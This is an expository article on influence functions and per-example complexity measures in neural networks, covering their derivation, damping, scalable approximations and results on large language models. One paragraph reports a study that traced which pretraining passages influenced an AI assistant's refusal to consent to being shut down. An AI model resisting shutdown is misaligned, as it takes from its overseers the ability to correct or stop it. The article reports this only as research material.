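# Influence functions and per-example complexity measures in trained neural networks

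## Background: two questions about a training example

Influence functions and per-example complexity measures each assign a number to a single example in a trained neural network's data. An influence function estimates how the trained model would change if that example counted for more or less in training. A per-example complexity measure estimates how precisely one must set the model's weights to preserve its behaviour on that example. Influence functions come from 1970s statistics and belong to training data attribution, which estimates how particular training examples affected a model's behaviour. The complexity measures come from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models whose parameters are partly redundant. Researchers have used both to find mislabelled data, and the two share much of their mathematics.

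### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Written as one long vector $w$, the weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training searches that space. For each training example $i$, say an image of a handwritten digit together with its label, a per-example loss $\ell_i(w)$ measures how badly the network with weights $w$ does on it. For a classifier the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The total loss is the sum over all $n$ examples,

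$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w),$$

and training produces a weight vector $w^*$ at which $L$ is small. The theory usually takes $w^*$ to be a local minimum, a point from which no small change of the weights lowers the total. Real training runs often stop a little short of one.

The total loss of a model with two weights can be pictured as the height of a landscape over a plane. Suppose the loss is $L(w_1,w_2) = 50w_1^2 + \tfrac12 w_2^2$, which is lowest at the origin. The gradient is the vector of slopes, here $(100w_1, w_2)$. It points uphill and is zero at the bottom. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measure how fast the slopes change. Here it has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the valley is steep in one direction and shallow in the other. A step of 0.1 from the origin along $w_1$ raises the loss by 0.5, while the same step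 along $w_2$ raises it by 0.005. Near any smooth minimum, a small displacement $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$.

The inverse of the Hessian describes how the minimum moves when the loss is tilted. For example, adding $w_1 + w_2$ to the loss moves the minimum by 0.01 along the steep direction and by 1 along the shallow one. Giving one training example a little extra weight tilts the loss in the same way, which is why the classical influence formula contains an inverse Hessian.

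### The counterfactual question and the precision question

One question about a training example is what the model would do if the example had been absent from training, or had counted for more. Koh and Liang (2017) built the method in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* on this question. The direct way to answer it is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and measuring what changed. If $w^*_{-i}$ minimises the total loss without example $i$, the effect of the deletion on another example $q$ is $\ell_q(w^*_{-i}) - \ell_q(w^*)$. This takes one training run per example. Koh and Liang used 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so a full answer for that small dataset would take 55,000 runs. An influence function replaces the deletion with a derivative computed at the model already trained.

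The precision question is how exactly one must set the weights for the model to handle this example. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) starts from a version of this question for the whole model, which is how many bits it takes to specify a minimum $w^*$ to within a tolerance. In a ball of weight vectors around $w^*$, some have a loss within the tolerance of the loss at $w^*$. If these vectors fill half the ball, one bit is enough to single them out, and if they fill a thousandth of it, about ten bits are needed. The local learning coefficient (LLC) gives the rate at which the number of bits grows as the tolerance shrinks. *Interpreting Complexity*, a post on LessWrong, divides an estimate of the LLC into one part per example. The intuition is that a network handles some inputs by a simple mechanism that still works after small changes to the weights, and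 others by an intricate one that does not.

Deleting an ordinary, well-drawn 7 labelled "7" from the training data and retraining has almost no effect on the network's loss on that image, because thousands of similar images remain. Slightly perturbing the weights also has little effect, because the network recognises the digit by features it uses for all the other 7s. Both effects are large for an equally well-drawn 7 that is mislabelled "1" and that the network has learned to classify as "1". The rest of the data pushes the network towards "7" on this image, so its weights must encode an exception. Retraining without the example removes the exception, and the loss on that image jumps. Perturbing the weights also raises the loss, because the exception is among the first things to be lost.

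Separate experiments support this for each measure. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and ranked the training emails by self-influence, the influence of an example on the model's loss for that same example. A simulated inspector who followed this ranking repaired the data with fewer checks than one who checked emails by highest loss or at random. *Interpreting Complexity* trained a two-layer network on MNIST with 10% of the labels wrong, until it was nearly perfect on both the mislabelled images and an ordinary test set. The mislabelled images had clearly higher per-example complexity. On MNIST without added errors, the images with high complexity were mostly misshapen or ambiguous digits, and a scatter plot showed no correlation between an image's complexity and its loss. The spam model was a logistic regression rather than a neural network,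 and neither experiment computed both measures on the same examples. So we can conclude that both measures can detect a wrong label, but not that they would rank a dataset in the same order.

The two rankings may well differ. Suppose the mislabelled 7 occurs twice in the training set. Deleting one copy has little effect because the network can still learn the exception from the other, but the exception is no easier to encode in the weights than it was with a single copy. A measure of precision could therefore still single out both copies, even though leave-one-out retraining would make each look unimportant.

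The two questions also take different inputs. Influence is defined for a training example and a quantity it might affect. The mislabelled 7 may have a large effect on its own loss, some effect on the loss for other sevens with the same slant, and none on the loss for a test image of a 3. Complexity is defined for a single example, and one can compute it even for an image that the network never saw in training. Asking what would change if that image had been absent is trivial, because it already was.

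Even in linear regression, influence combines two quantities that one might want to keep separate: how badly the model fits a data point, and how much the point's position among the inputs lets it pull the fit towards itself. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) combined them into one measure of how far the fitted coefficients move when one deletes the point. It gave an example of four imaginary points whose standardised errors ranged from 1 to about 5.2 but whose influence was identical, because the better-fitted points had positions that gave them more pull. One therefore cannot tell from the influence measure alone whether a point is an outlier or has unusual inputs.

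### Singular models

The landscape with curvatures 100 and 1 had a single lowest point and an invertible Hessian. Neural networks lack these properties, and the simplest reason is the ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling every weight that leads into such a unit, including its bias, doubles its output. Halving every weight that leads out of it then gives the next layer the same input as before, so the network computes the same function with different weights.

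The smallest example has one incoming weight $u$ and one outgoing weight $v$, so that the network computes $v\max(0, ux)$. Train it to output 1 at $x=1$ with squared error. For positive $u$ the loss is $(uv-1)^2$, which is zero at every point of the curve $uv=1$: at $(1,1)$, at $(2,\tfrac12)$, at $(4,\tfrac14)$ and so on. The valley has a flat floor. At $(1,1)$ the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

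The vector $(1,-1)$ points along the valley floor, where one weight grows as the other shrinks. A matrix that turns a non-zero vector into zero has no inverse, because the vector can't be recovered from the result. A push along the floor meets no resistance, so the distance the minimum should move is undefined.

Lau and colleagues, following the statistician Sumio Watanabe, call a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameters must always give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly those distributions respond to small changes in the parameters, must be positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. A network with 256 ReLU units in its hidden layer has at least 256 flat directions of the doubling-and-halving kind, one for each unit in use. The steepness of the valley also varies along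 its floor. The curvature across the floor is 4 at $(1,1)$ and 8.5 at $(2,\tfrac12)$, although the two networks behave identically. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) conclude in *The Loss Kernel* that the size of an individual weight or gradient is not always meaningful on its own.

Exact symmetries of this kind would be manageable by themselves. The loss of every example is constant along the floor, so no example's gradient has a component in that direction, and one could leave the direction out. Directions that are only nearly flat cause more trouble. A curvature of 0.0001 becomes 10,000 in the inverse, and a small error in the gradient along that direction can then outweigh everything else. Some minima have no useful quadratic shape. Lau and colleagues give the example $L = w_1^2w_2^4$, whose Hessian at the origin is all zeros even though the loss rises along every straight line from it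 except the two axes.

### From one weight vector to a distribution

If many weight vectors do the job about equally well, one can study all of them instead of the one that training happened to reach. A posterior over weights does this. It is a probability distribution that gives every weight vector a share, larger for vectors with lower total loss and larger for vectors that seemed plausible before any data came in. The second ingredient is the prior. In symbols,

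$$p(w) \propto e^{-L(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is the prior and the sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Under a flat prior, a weight vector whose total loss is higher by 1 has a density about 2.7 times smaller, and one whose loss is higher by 10 has a density about 22,000 times smaller. The exponential is there for a reason. When each $\ell_i$ is a negative log-probability, $e^{-L(w)}$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to all the training labels together, and the formula is Bayes' rule.

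For a large network, the full posterior is infeasible to compute, and it would also cover many solutions other than the trained one. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a bell-shaped prior centred at $w^*$, as Lau and colleagues had done, to keep the distribution near the trained weights. This local posterior still works where the loss is flat in some directions, because the prior limits how far the distribution spreads along them and the method doesn't require inverting a matrix.

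The counterfactual question becomes how averages over the distribution change when one example's loss counts for more. The precision question becomes how much an example's average loss over the distribution exceeds its loss at $w^*$.

### History

The idea of influence as a derivative entered statistics through robust estimation, the search for methods that a few bad data points cannot ruin. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what he described as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", though Koh and Liang trace a similar idea to Louis Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife of 1972. Cook studied deletion instead, and showed in 1977 that in linear regression a single fit to the full data is enough to compute the effect of removing any one point. The two approaches did not combine easily, and Cook (1986) thought that for diagnostics based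 on reweighting cases the influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help". Most of the early experiments were tiny (one that Koh and Liang cite had 24 data points and 10 parameters), and their own 2017 paper applied the method to image-recognition networks. Singular learning theory developed separately. Watanabe defined the learning coefficient of a whole model class in 2001 and set out the theory in a 2009 book. Lau and colleagues adapted the coefficient to a single trained network in 2023, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of AI models, includes their version. Kreer and colleagues connected influence functions to singular learning theory by computing influence from the same kind of local posterior that Lau and colleagues had used to estimate complexity.

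### Notation and sign

Suppose example $i$ gets an extra weight $\varepsilon$, so the total loss becomes $L(w) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(w)$, and let $w^*(\varepsilon)$ be the minimum near $w^*$. The example counts twice at $\varepsilon = 1$ and is absent at $\varepsilon = -1$. The influence of example $i$ on a quantity $\phi$ of the trained model is the derivative of $\phi(w^*(\varepsilon))$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$.

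A model with a single parameter shows how the derivative relates to deletion. Fitting one number to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by least squares gives their mean, 4. The influence of the last point on the mean is $(10-4)/5 = 1.2$, so the derivative predicts that removing the point will lower the mean by 1.2. Removing it actually lowers the mean to 2.5, a drop of 1.5. The prediction has the right direction and roughly the right size, but it is not exact because deletion is a finite step.

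When $\phi$ is the loss on some query example, a negative influence means that giving the training example more weight lowers the query's loss, so the training example helps. Not all published scores follow this convention. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines the score as minus the derivative, so a positive score marks a training example that supports the prediction. The scale also varies. Koh and Liang average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so removal corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$ in their formulas. Kreer and colleagues sum the loss, as above, and write the full weight $1+\varepsilon$ as $\beta_i$. This $\beta_i$ is unrelated to the inverse temperature $\beta$, which multiplies the whole loss in the local posterior. Increasing $\beta$ keeps the sampled weights closer to minimal loss.

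## How influence functions are derived and computed

### The formula

An influence is a derivative with respect to retraining, but one can compute it without retraining, because the minimum obeys an equation. As before, $w^*(\varepsilon)$ is the minimum of $L(w)+\varepsilon\,\ell_i(w)$ near $w^*$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla L(w^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(w^*(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

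As $\varepsilon$ changes, the minimum has to move in such a way that this stays true. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\left[\nabla^2 L + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2\ell_i\right]\frac{dw^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell_i = 0.$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ the bracket is the Hessian $H$, and so $dw^*/d\varepsilon = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(w^*)$. The chain rule turns this movement of the weights into a change in the quantity $\phi$:

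$$\mathrm{IF}(i,\phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(w^*).$$

The last factor, $\nabla\ell_i$, is the gradient of the training example's loss and measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights. It is close to zero for an example that the network already fits with high confidence. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the weights, which is small in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The first factor, $\nabla\phi$, measures how much $\phi$ responds to that change.

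Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out a factor, using logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST. Without the part of the gradient that depends on the training example's loss, many well-fitted images appeared influential when they had almost no influence. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, though many of the harmful images were 7s. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either.

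Deleting example $i$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1$, so the predicted change in $\phi$ is $-\mathrm{IF}(i,\phi)$. In the earlier example, the predicted drop in the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 was 1.2 instead of 1.5 because the formula does not account for the curvature removed with the point. With the loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$ for each point, the gradient for the last point is $-6$ and the Hessian for all five is 5, so the predicted drop is $6/5=1.2$. The remaining four points have a Hessian of 4, which gives the correct drop of $6/4=1.5$. In a large dataset, one example usually contributes little of the curvature, so the error is small.

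The error can be much larger for groups, because the first-order prediction for a group is the sum of the individual influences. The influence of the point 4 on the mean is zero, so the formula predicts that deleting 4 and 10 together will lower the mean by 1.2. The mean actually falls by 2. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added second-order terms for this reason. On linear models, the resulting scores correlated better with the true effect of removing a group.

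### Assumptions and damping

The derivation assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum, the Hessian is invertible, the change is small and the losses have second derivatives. Neural networks routinely violate the first two assumptions. Koh and Liang trained a small image network with 2,616 weights for 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 steps still lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian can have negative eigenvalues away from a minimum, and even at a minimum it has no inverse if the model is singular, because the loss is flat in some directions. Retraining from a new random start may also end in a different minimum, in which case there is no single path $w^*(\varepsilon)$ to differentiate.

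Results from a simpler model suggest that kinks such as the one in the ReLU matter less than one might expect. Koh and Liang computed influences for a linear classifier whose loss has a kink. The formula greatly overestimated the effect of deleting examples, because the second derivative does not depend on how close an example is to the kink. When they smoothed the kink slightly for the influence calculation only, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95.

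The usual remedy for a Hessian without an inverse is damping, which adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$ to the loss to keep the weights near their trained values $w^*$. The penalty has zero gradient at $w^*$, so it doesn't move the minimum, and it adds curvature $\lambda$ in every direction. The formula then uses $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ instead of $H^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This inverse exists if $\lambda$ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue of $H$.

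Along a direction with curvature $h$, damping divides by $h+\lambda$ instead of $h$. With $\lambda=0.01$, this barely changes the inverses of curvatures of 100 and 1, but the inverse of a curvature of 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to about 99. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, describe damping as a soft cut-off that multiplies each direction's undamped contribution by $h/(h+\lambda)$. This factor is about 1% for the curvature of 0.0001 and at least 99% for the other two.

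Damping changes the counterfactual that influence functions estimate, because it acts as a penalty on moving the weights away from their trained values. Real retraining has no such penalty and can move the weights far along directions of low curvature. For an image network that had not converged, Koh and Liang used a damping of 0.01 with the loss averaged over examples. Their predictions for the 100 most influential images had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured effects of deletion. However, they measured those effects by continuing training from the existing weights, which favours a method that assumes the weights stay close to them.

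Most work on neural networks also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which is the Hessian one would get if the network's outputs were linear in its weights. The curvatures of $G$ are never negative. If training of the two-weight network from the previous section, with loss $(uv-1)^2$, stopped early at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the Hessian would have curvatures 1.5 and $-0.5$ along its principal directions, while $G$ would have 1 and 0. Adding any positive damping to $G$ makes it invertible. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) use this damped matrix in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* and interpret the result as an approximation to the proximal Bregman response function, a counterfactual in which both the weights and the outputs stay near those of the trained model.

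### Iterative solvers

For a network with a billion weights, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. But the formula uses only the product of the inverse with one vector, so one can compute $s=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\phi$ once per query and take its dot product with each training example's gradient. Multiplying $G$ or $H$ by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require forming the matrix, so one can find $s$ by repeated multiplication.

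Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large systems of equations, does this accurately, but each step passes over the whole dataset. Koh and Liang found it faster to use LiSSA, an algorithm that works from small random samples. It rests on the geometric series $1/a = 1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$, which holds for any number $a$ between 0 and 2 and has an equivalent for matrices. Starting from $r_0=\nabla\phi$, one repeats

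$$r_j = \nabla\phi + \left(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\right)r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a few examples and $\alpha$ is a step size small enough for the series to converge. For large $j$, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $s$. On a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate influences, with a single image per step.

Deep networks are harder because their curvatures differ so much. The steepest direction limits $\alpha$, so the shallow directions converge slowly. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, a step size of 0.01 converges in one step along the steep direction but takes about 460 steps to come within 1% of the answer along the shallow one. A direction with curvature 0.01 would take about 46,000. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping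 early has the same effect as more damping. After $J$ steps the extra damping is about $1/(\alpha J)$, or 0.1 after 1,000 steps at this step size. In their experiments the best step size varied from 0.01 to 1 between datasets, and the quality of the scores depended heavily on it. Each query may need its own run of thousands of steps.

### EK-FAC and ASTRA

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids the iterations by simplifying $G$ enough to invert it directly. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of $G$ has $10^{12}$ entries. But the gradient for all million weights can be computed from 2,000 numbers, which are the entries of the vector $a$ of values entering the layer and the gradient $b$ with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight from input $k$ to output $j$ is $b_ja_k$.

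The first approximation is to ignore any curvature that links weights in different layers. The second is to treat $a$ and $b$ as statistically independent. The layer's part of $G$ then becomes

$$\hat G = A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[bb^\top],$$

where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ collects every product of an entry of $A$ with an entry of $S$. To estimate $S$, one draws labels from the model's own predictions instead of using the true labels, because that choice yields $G$. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so it is enough to invert two matrices of a million entries each.

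The eigenvalue correction reduces the error from assuming independence. The principal directions (eigenvectors) of $A$ and $S$ combine into a million directions for the layer, one per weight. The correction replaces the curvature that $A$ and $S$ give along each direction with the mean squared gradient along it. For a query, one rotates $\nabla\phi$ into these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotates back. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the layer's mean curvature.

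The fitting takes a lot of computation but happens only once per model. For a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the stored matrices take three times as much memory as the weights, and more if the numbers differ. The main weakness is that more computation can't remove the error, because the links between layers are still missing and the directions may be wrong. Text is harder to handle because each weight's gradient is a sum over tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. Grosse and colleagues fit the directions as if the tokens were independent, then measure the curvatures on the full sums. On small datasets and a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster over several queries. Accuracy here means agreement with the proximal Bregman response function, not with retraining.

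ASTRA, the method of Wang and colleagues, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it by repeating

$$s \leftarrow s-\alpha(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\left[(\tilde G+\lambda I)s-\nabla\phi\right].$$

The bracket is the error in the equation at the current $s$, and it averages to zero only at the exact solution. Errors in $\hat G$ therefore affect how quickly the iteration converges, but not the solution it converges to. Multiplying by the EK-FAC inverse evens out the steep and shallow directions, so the procedure usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and one step size worked on all four datasets in a direct comparison with the plain solver. Each query needs its own run, but this adds little computation if the gradients of the whole training set will be computed anyway. The resulting scores predicted the effects of retraining better than EK-FAC scores in almost every setting, with the largest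 improvement for a convolutional image network.

### Compressed gradients: TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar

Even with a perfect inverse, finding the most influential examples for a query requires computing a gradient for every candidate. For a language model's whole training corpus, this would take about as much compute as training the model. One way to avoid repeating this computation is to compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers, store it and reuse it for every later query.

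Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, start by turning a classifier into a logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, they consider the output $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and replace it with its linear approximation around the trained weights. The gradient of $f$ on each example then plays the part of that example's input. Multiplying these gradients by a random matrix shortens them to vectors $x_i$ while roughly preserving their dot products. The score of example $i$ for a query $q$ is

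$$x_q^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where the rows of $X$ are the shortened training gradients. The matrix $X^\top X$ stands in for the Hessian, and $1-p_i$ is small for well-fitted examples. A full logistic regression formula would also weight each example in $X^\top X$ by $p_i(1-p_i)$, but Park and colleagues found that this made little difference and left it out.

TRAK then averages its scores over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero. Two models trained on the same data can behave differently because of the random seed, and averaging removes these differences, which the data can't explain. With a handful of models, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as methods that need thousands. But its scores describe what a training procedure tends to produce, and someone who wants to explain one particular network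 may want to keep the effects of its seed.

Random compression also takes a lot of memory, since reducing the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would require a 128-terabyte matrix. LoGra, from Choe and colleagues, uses the same structure as EK-FAC. It compresses $a$ and $b$ separately and multiplies the resulting short vectors, so it never has to form the full gradient. The two sets of compression matrices take about one gigabyte. On Llama3-8B-Instruct and a dataset of a billion tokens, LoGra had up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC and used a fifth of the GPU memory.

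LoGra's compression can be random, or it can keep the directions of highest curvature. Choe and colleagues justify keeping only those directions on the grounds that damping already suppresses the low-curvature ones. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that dropping the low-curvature directions loses useful information. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, restricting the calculation to high-curvature directions made the scores worse at predicting the results of retraining, and the scores kept improving as the solver resolved directions of lower and lower curvature. A direction with zero curvature carries no gradient and can be dropped safely, but one with slight curvature may carry a real signal. The experiment used very light damping to make the effect visible, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy LoGra loses at ordinary settings.

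Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) built TrackStar to search an entire pretraining corpus, and describe it in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. For each example, they divide every component of the gradient by its typical size, which the training optimiser has already estimated, and compress the result to 65,536 numbers. They then multiply by the inverse square root of a matrix $R$, which is used in place of the Hessian, and scale the vector to length one. The score is the dot product of two such vectors.

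TrackStar builds $R$ mostly from the query gradients, because otherwise the highest-scoring examples tended to resemble the question template in wording. Scaling each gradient to length one keeps a few examples with huge gradients from appearing at the top of every list. It also discards the gradient's magnitude, so a TrackStar score ranks examples but no longer estimates how much the model's loss would change.

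### Plain gradient similarity

The crudest approximation drops the inverse and uses $-\nabla\phi^\top\nabla\ell_i$. To first order, this is the change in $\phi$ per unit of step size from one step of gradient descent on example $i$. TracIn, a method from 2020, sums such products over several checkpoints saved during training.

Ignoring curvature can reverse the sign of an influence estimate. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, suppose the training example has gradient $(10,1)$ and the query's loss has gradient $(1,-5)$. The dot product is $10-5=5$, so the training example appears to lower the query's loss. Including the inverse Hessian changes the result to $0.1-5=-4.9$, which means the example raises the loss. Grosse and colleagues found that, on their 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences by EK-FAC clearly shared tokens with the query, while those by gradient similarity had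 no noticeable relationship to it.

### Influence in language models

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four pretrained language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest network in earlier work on influence functions had 300 million parameters. They took $\phi$ to be the log-probability of a given completion after a given prompt, and scored 512-token passages from the pretraining data. For some queries, they first picked the 10,000 passages whose distinctive words overlapped most with the query's. This took little compute, but it missed influential passages with different wording. For other queries, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages, and spread the computation across many queries by holding their compressed gradients in memory at once.

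Influence was concentrated in a small share of passages, but no single passage dominated. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the completion by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no passage had an influence above 1 for any of the eight queries whose distributions were plotted, and values above 0.1 were rare. The completions were therefore probably not recitations of a few memorised passages.

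The influential passages became more abstract as the models grew. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages only had words in common with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passages included a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave a ship's computer behind, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The larger models also showed more influence across languages.

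Influence depended on word order more than this abstraction would suggest. A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion, and reversing the order reduced the influence to nearly zero. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a passage that gives the name before mentioning the office would therefore have almost no influence.

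These findings come from a calculation that covered only the multilayer perceptron layers of pretrained models, although many of the queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant. Grosse and colleagues also left out of their main examples any passage whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, since such passages often looked irrelevant. They could not tell whether these influences were real or errors of the algorithm.

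Chang and colleagues have since searched much more widely, scoring all 365 million examples (160 billion tokens) in the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model, without any filtering. They also showed that results from a small pool of candidates can be misleading. They tested how well each method retrieved sentences that support a given fact, using mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Their version of TRAK scored 0.401 with about 300 candidates per query, but 0.001 with 19.6 million.

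TrackStar was better than earlier gradient methods at finding text that states the fact, but BM25, a decades-old formula for keyword search, was better still. Chang and colleagues also took one extra training step on each retrieved example and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar's examples raised it more than BM25's. Many of TrackStar's examples didn't contain the fact but reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common or what sort of answer a question calls for. The overlap between influential and fact-stating text grew with model size and the amount of training. The extra-step test is imperfect because it shows what an additional copy of an example does to a finished model, not what would have happened without the original.

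More recent work has focused on the inverse Hessian. ASTRA computes it more accurately, while the sampling method of Kreer and colleagues avoids it. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on GPT-2, a language model small enough for them to fine-tune 1,000 times and compare the scores with the results of retraining.

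## Which change in training a score predicts

Deleting an example from training can mean several different experiments. Without the example, one can retrain the model from its original starting weights, retrain it from new random ones, or continue training the finished model. A score that predicts the result of one experiment well can be badly wrong about another.

A toy model with two weights shows how large the difference can be. Example A has the loss $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$ and example B has the loss $\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2$, so each example alone determines one weight. Both weights start at zero, and 50 steps of gradient descent with step size 0.1 bring them to about 0.995. Once B is deleted, nothing moves $w_2$. Retraining from zero therefore leaves $w_2$ at zero and the loss on B at 0.5, while continuing from the trained weights leaves $w_2$ at about 0.995 and the loss on B near zero. The influence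 formula predicts that the loss on B will rise by only about 0.00003, because the model already fits B and the gradient of B's loss is almost zero. This prediction matches what happens when training continues, but not when the model is retrained from zero.

### Retraining from scratch

The most direct target is leave-one-out retraining, a second complete training run without example $i$. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) call this cold-start retraining, as opposed to warm-start retraining, which continues from the trained weights. Anyone who plans to filter a dataset before training the next model needs the cold-start result.

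If the loss has a single minimum, as in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, both kinds of retraining end in the same place. Neural networks have many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. On a quadratic loss with many minima, gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting point. Without B, every point with $w_1=1$ is a minimum of the toy loss. The closest one to $(0,0)$ is $(1,0)$, while the closest one to $(0.995, 0.995)$ is $(1, 0.995)$. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, would slowly shrink $w_2$ in the continued run, and the two results would eventually agree.

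Cold-start retraining also depends on the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the batches. In a large dataset, the variation between seeds can be much greater than the effect of one example, so a single pair of runs may give little information about that effect. Using the same starting weights and batch order in both runs reduces the noise, but the result then applies only to that seed.

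### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues looked for a quantity that influence functions do predict in neural networks, given that practical versions use damping, the Gauss–Newton matrix and weights that have not fully converged. Write $w^s$ for the weights at which training stopped, $y_j(w)$ for the network's outputs on example $j$, and $c_j(y)$ for the loss as a function of those outputs. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives, for each extra weight $\varepsilon$ on example $i$, the weights $w$ that minimise

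$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(y_j(w),\,y_j(w^s)\big) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w^s\rVert^2,$$

where $D_j$ is the Bregman divergence

$$D_j(y,y^s) = c_j(y)-c_j(y^s)-\nabla c_j(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

As before, $\varepsilon=-1$ stands for deletion. Bae and colleagues average the divergences instead of summing them, so their damping of 0.001 corresponds to $0.001n$ in this formula.

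The Bregman term replaces the training loss. It measures how far the loss at the new outputs lies above the tangent drawn at the old outputs, so it is zero when the outputs have not changed and never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs. For the squared error $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$ it equals $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$, which does not depend on the label $t$. For the cross-entropy loss used in classification, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. In both cases, minimising it is equivalent to training with the trained model's own predictions as labels. The term $\varepsilon\,\ell_i(w)$ is the change in training being studied. With $\varepsilon=-1$, a higher loss on example $i$ lowers the objective. The last term is the damping penalty from the previous section.

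Replacing the training loss separates the effect of removing a point from the effect of further training. Suppose a single number is fitted to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, but training stops too early, at 3 instead of 4. Continuing without the 10 lowers the estimate to 2.5, a drop of 0.5. Continuing with all five points would have raised it to 4, so the removal accounts for a drop of 1.5 and the extra training for a rise of 1. The Bregman term removes the rise by making 3 the target for all five points, so that the stopping point is a minimum. Minimising the objective without damping then gives 1.25, a drop of 1.75. The influence formula at 3 gives $7/5=1.4$, which is again too low because the formula still includes the deleted point's curvature.

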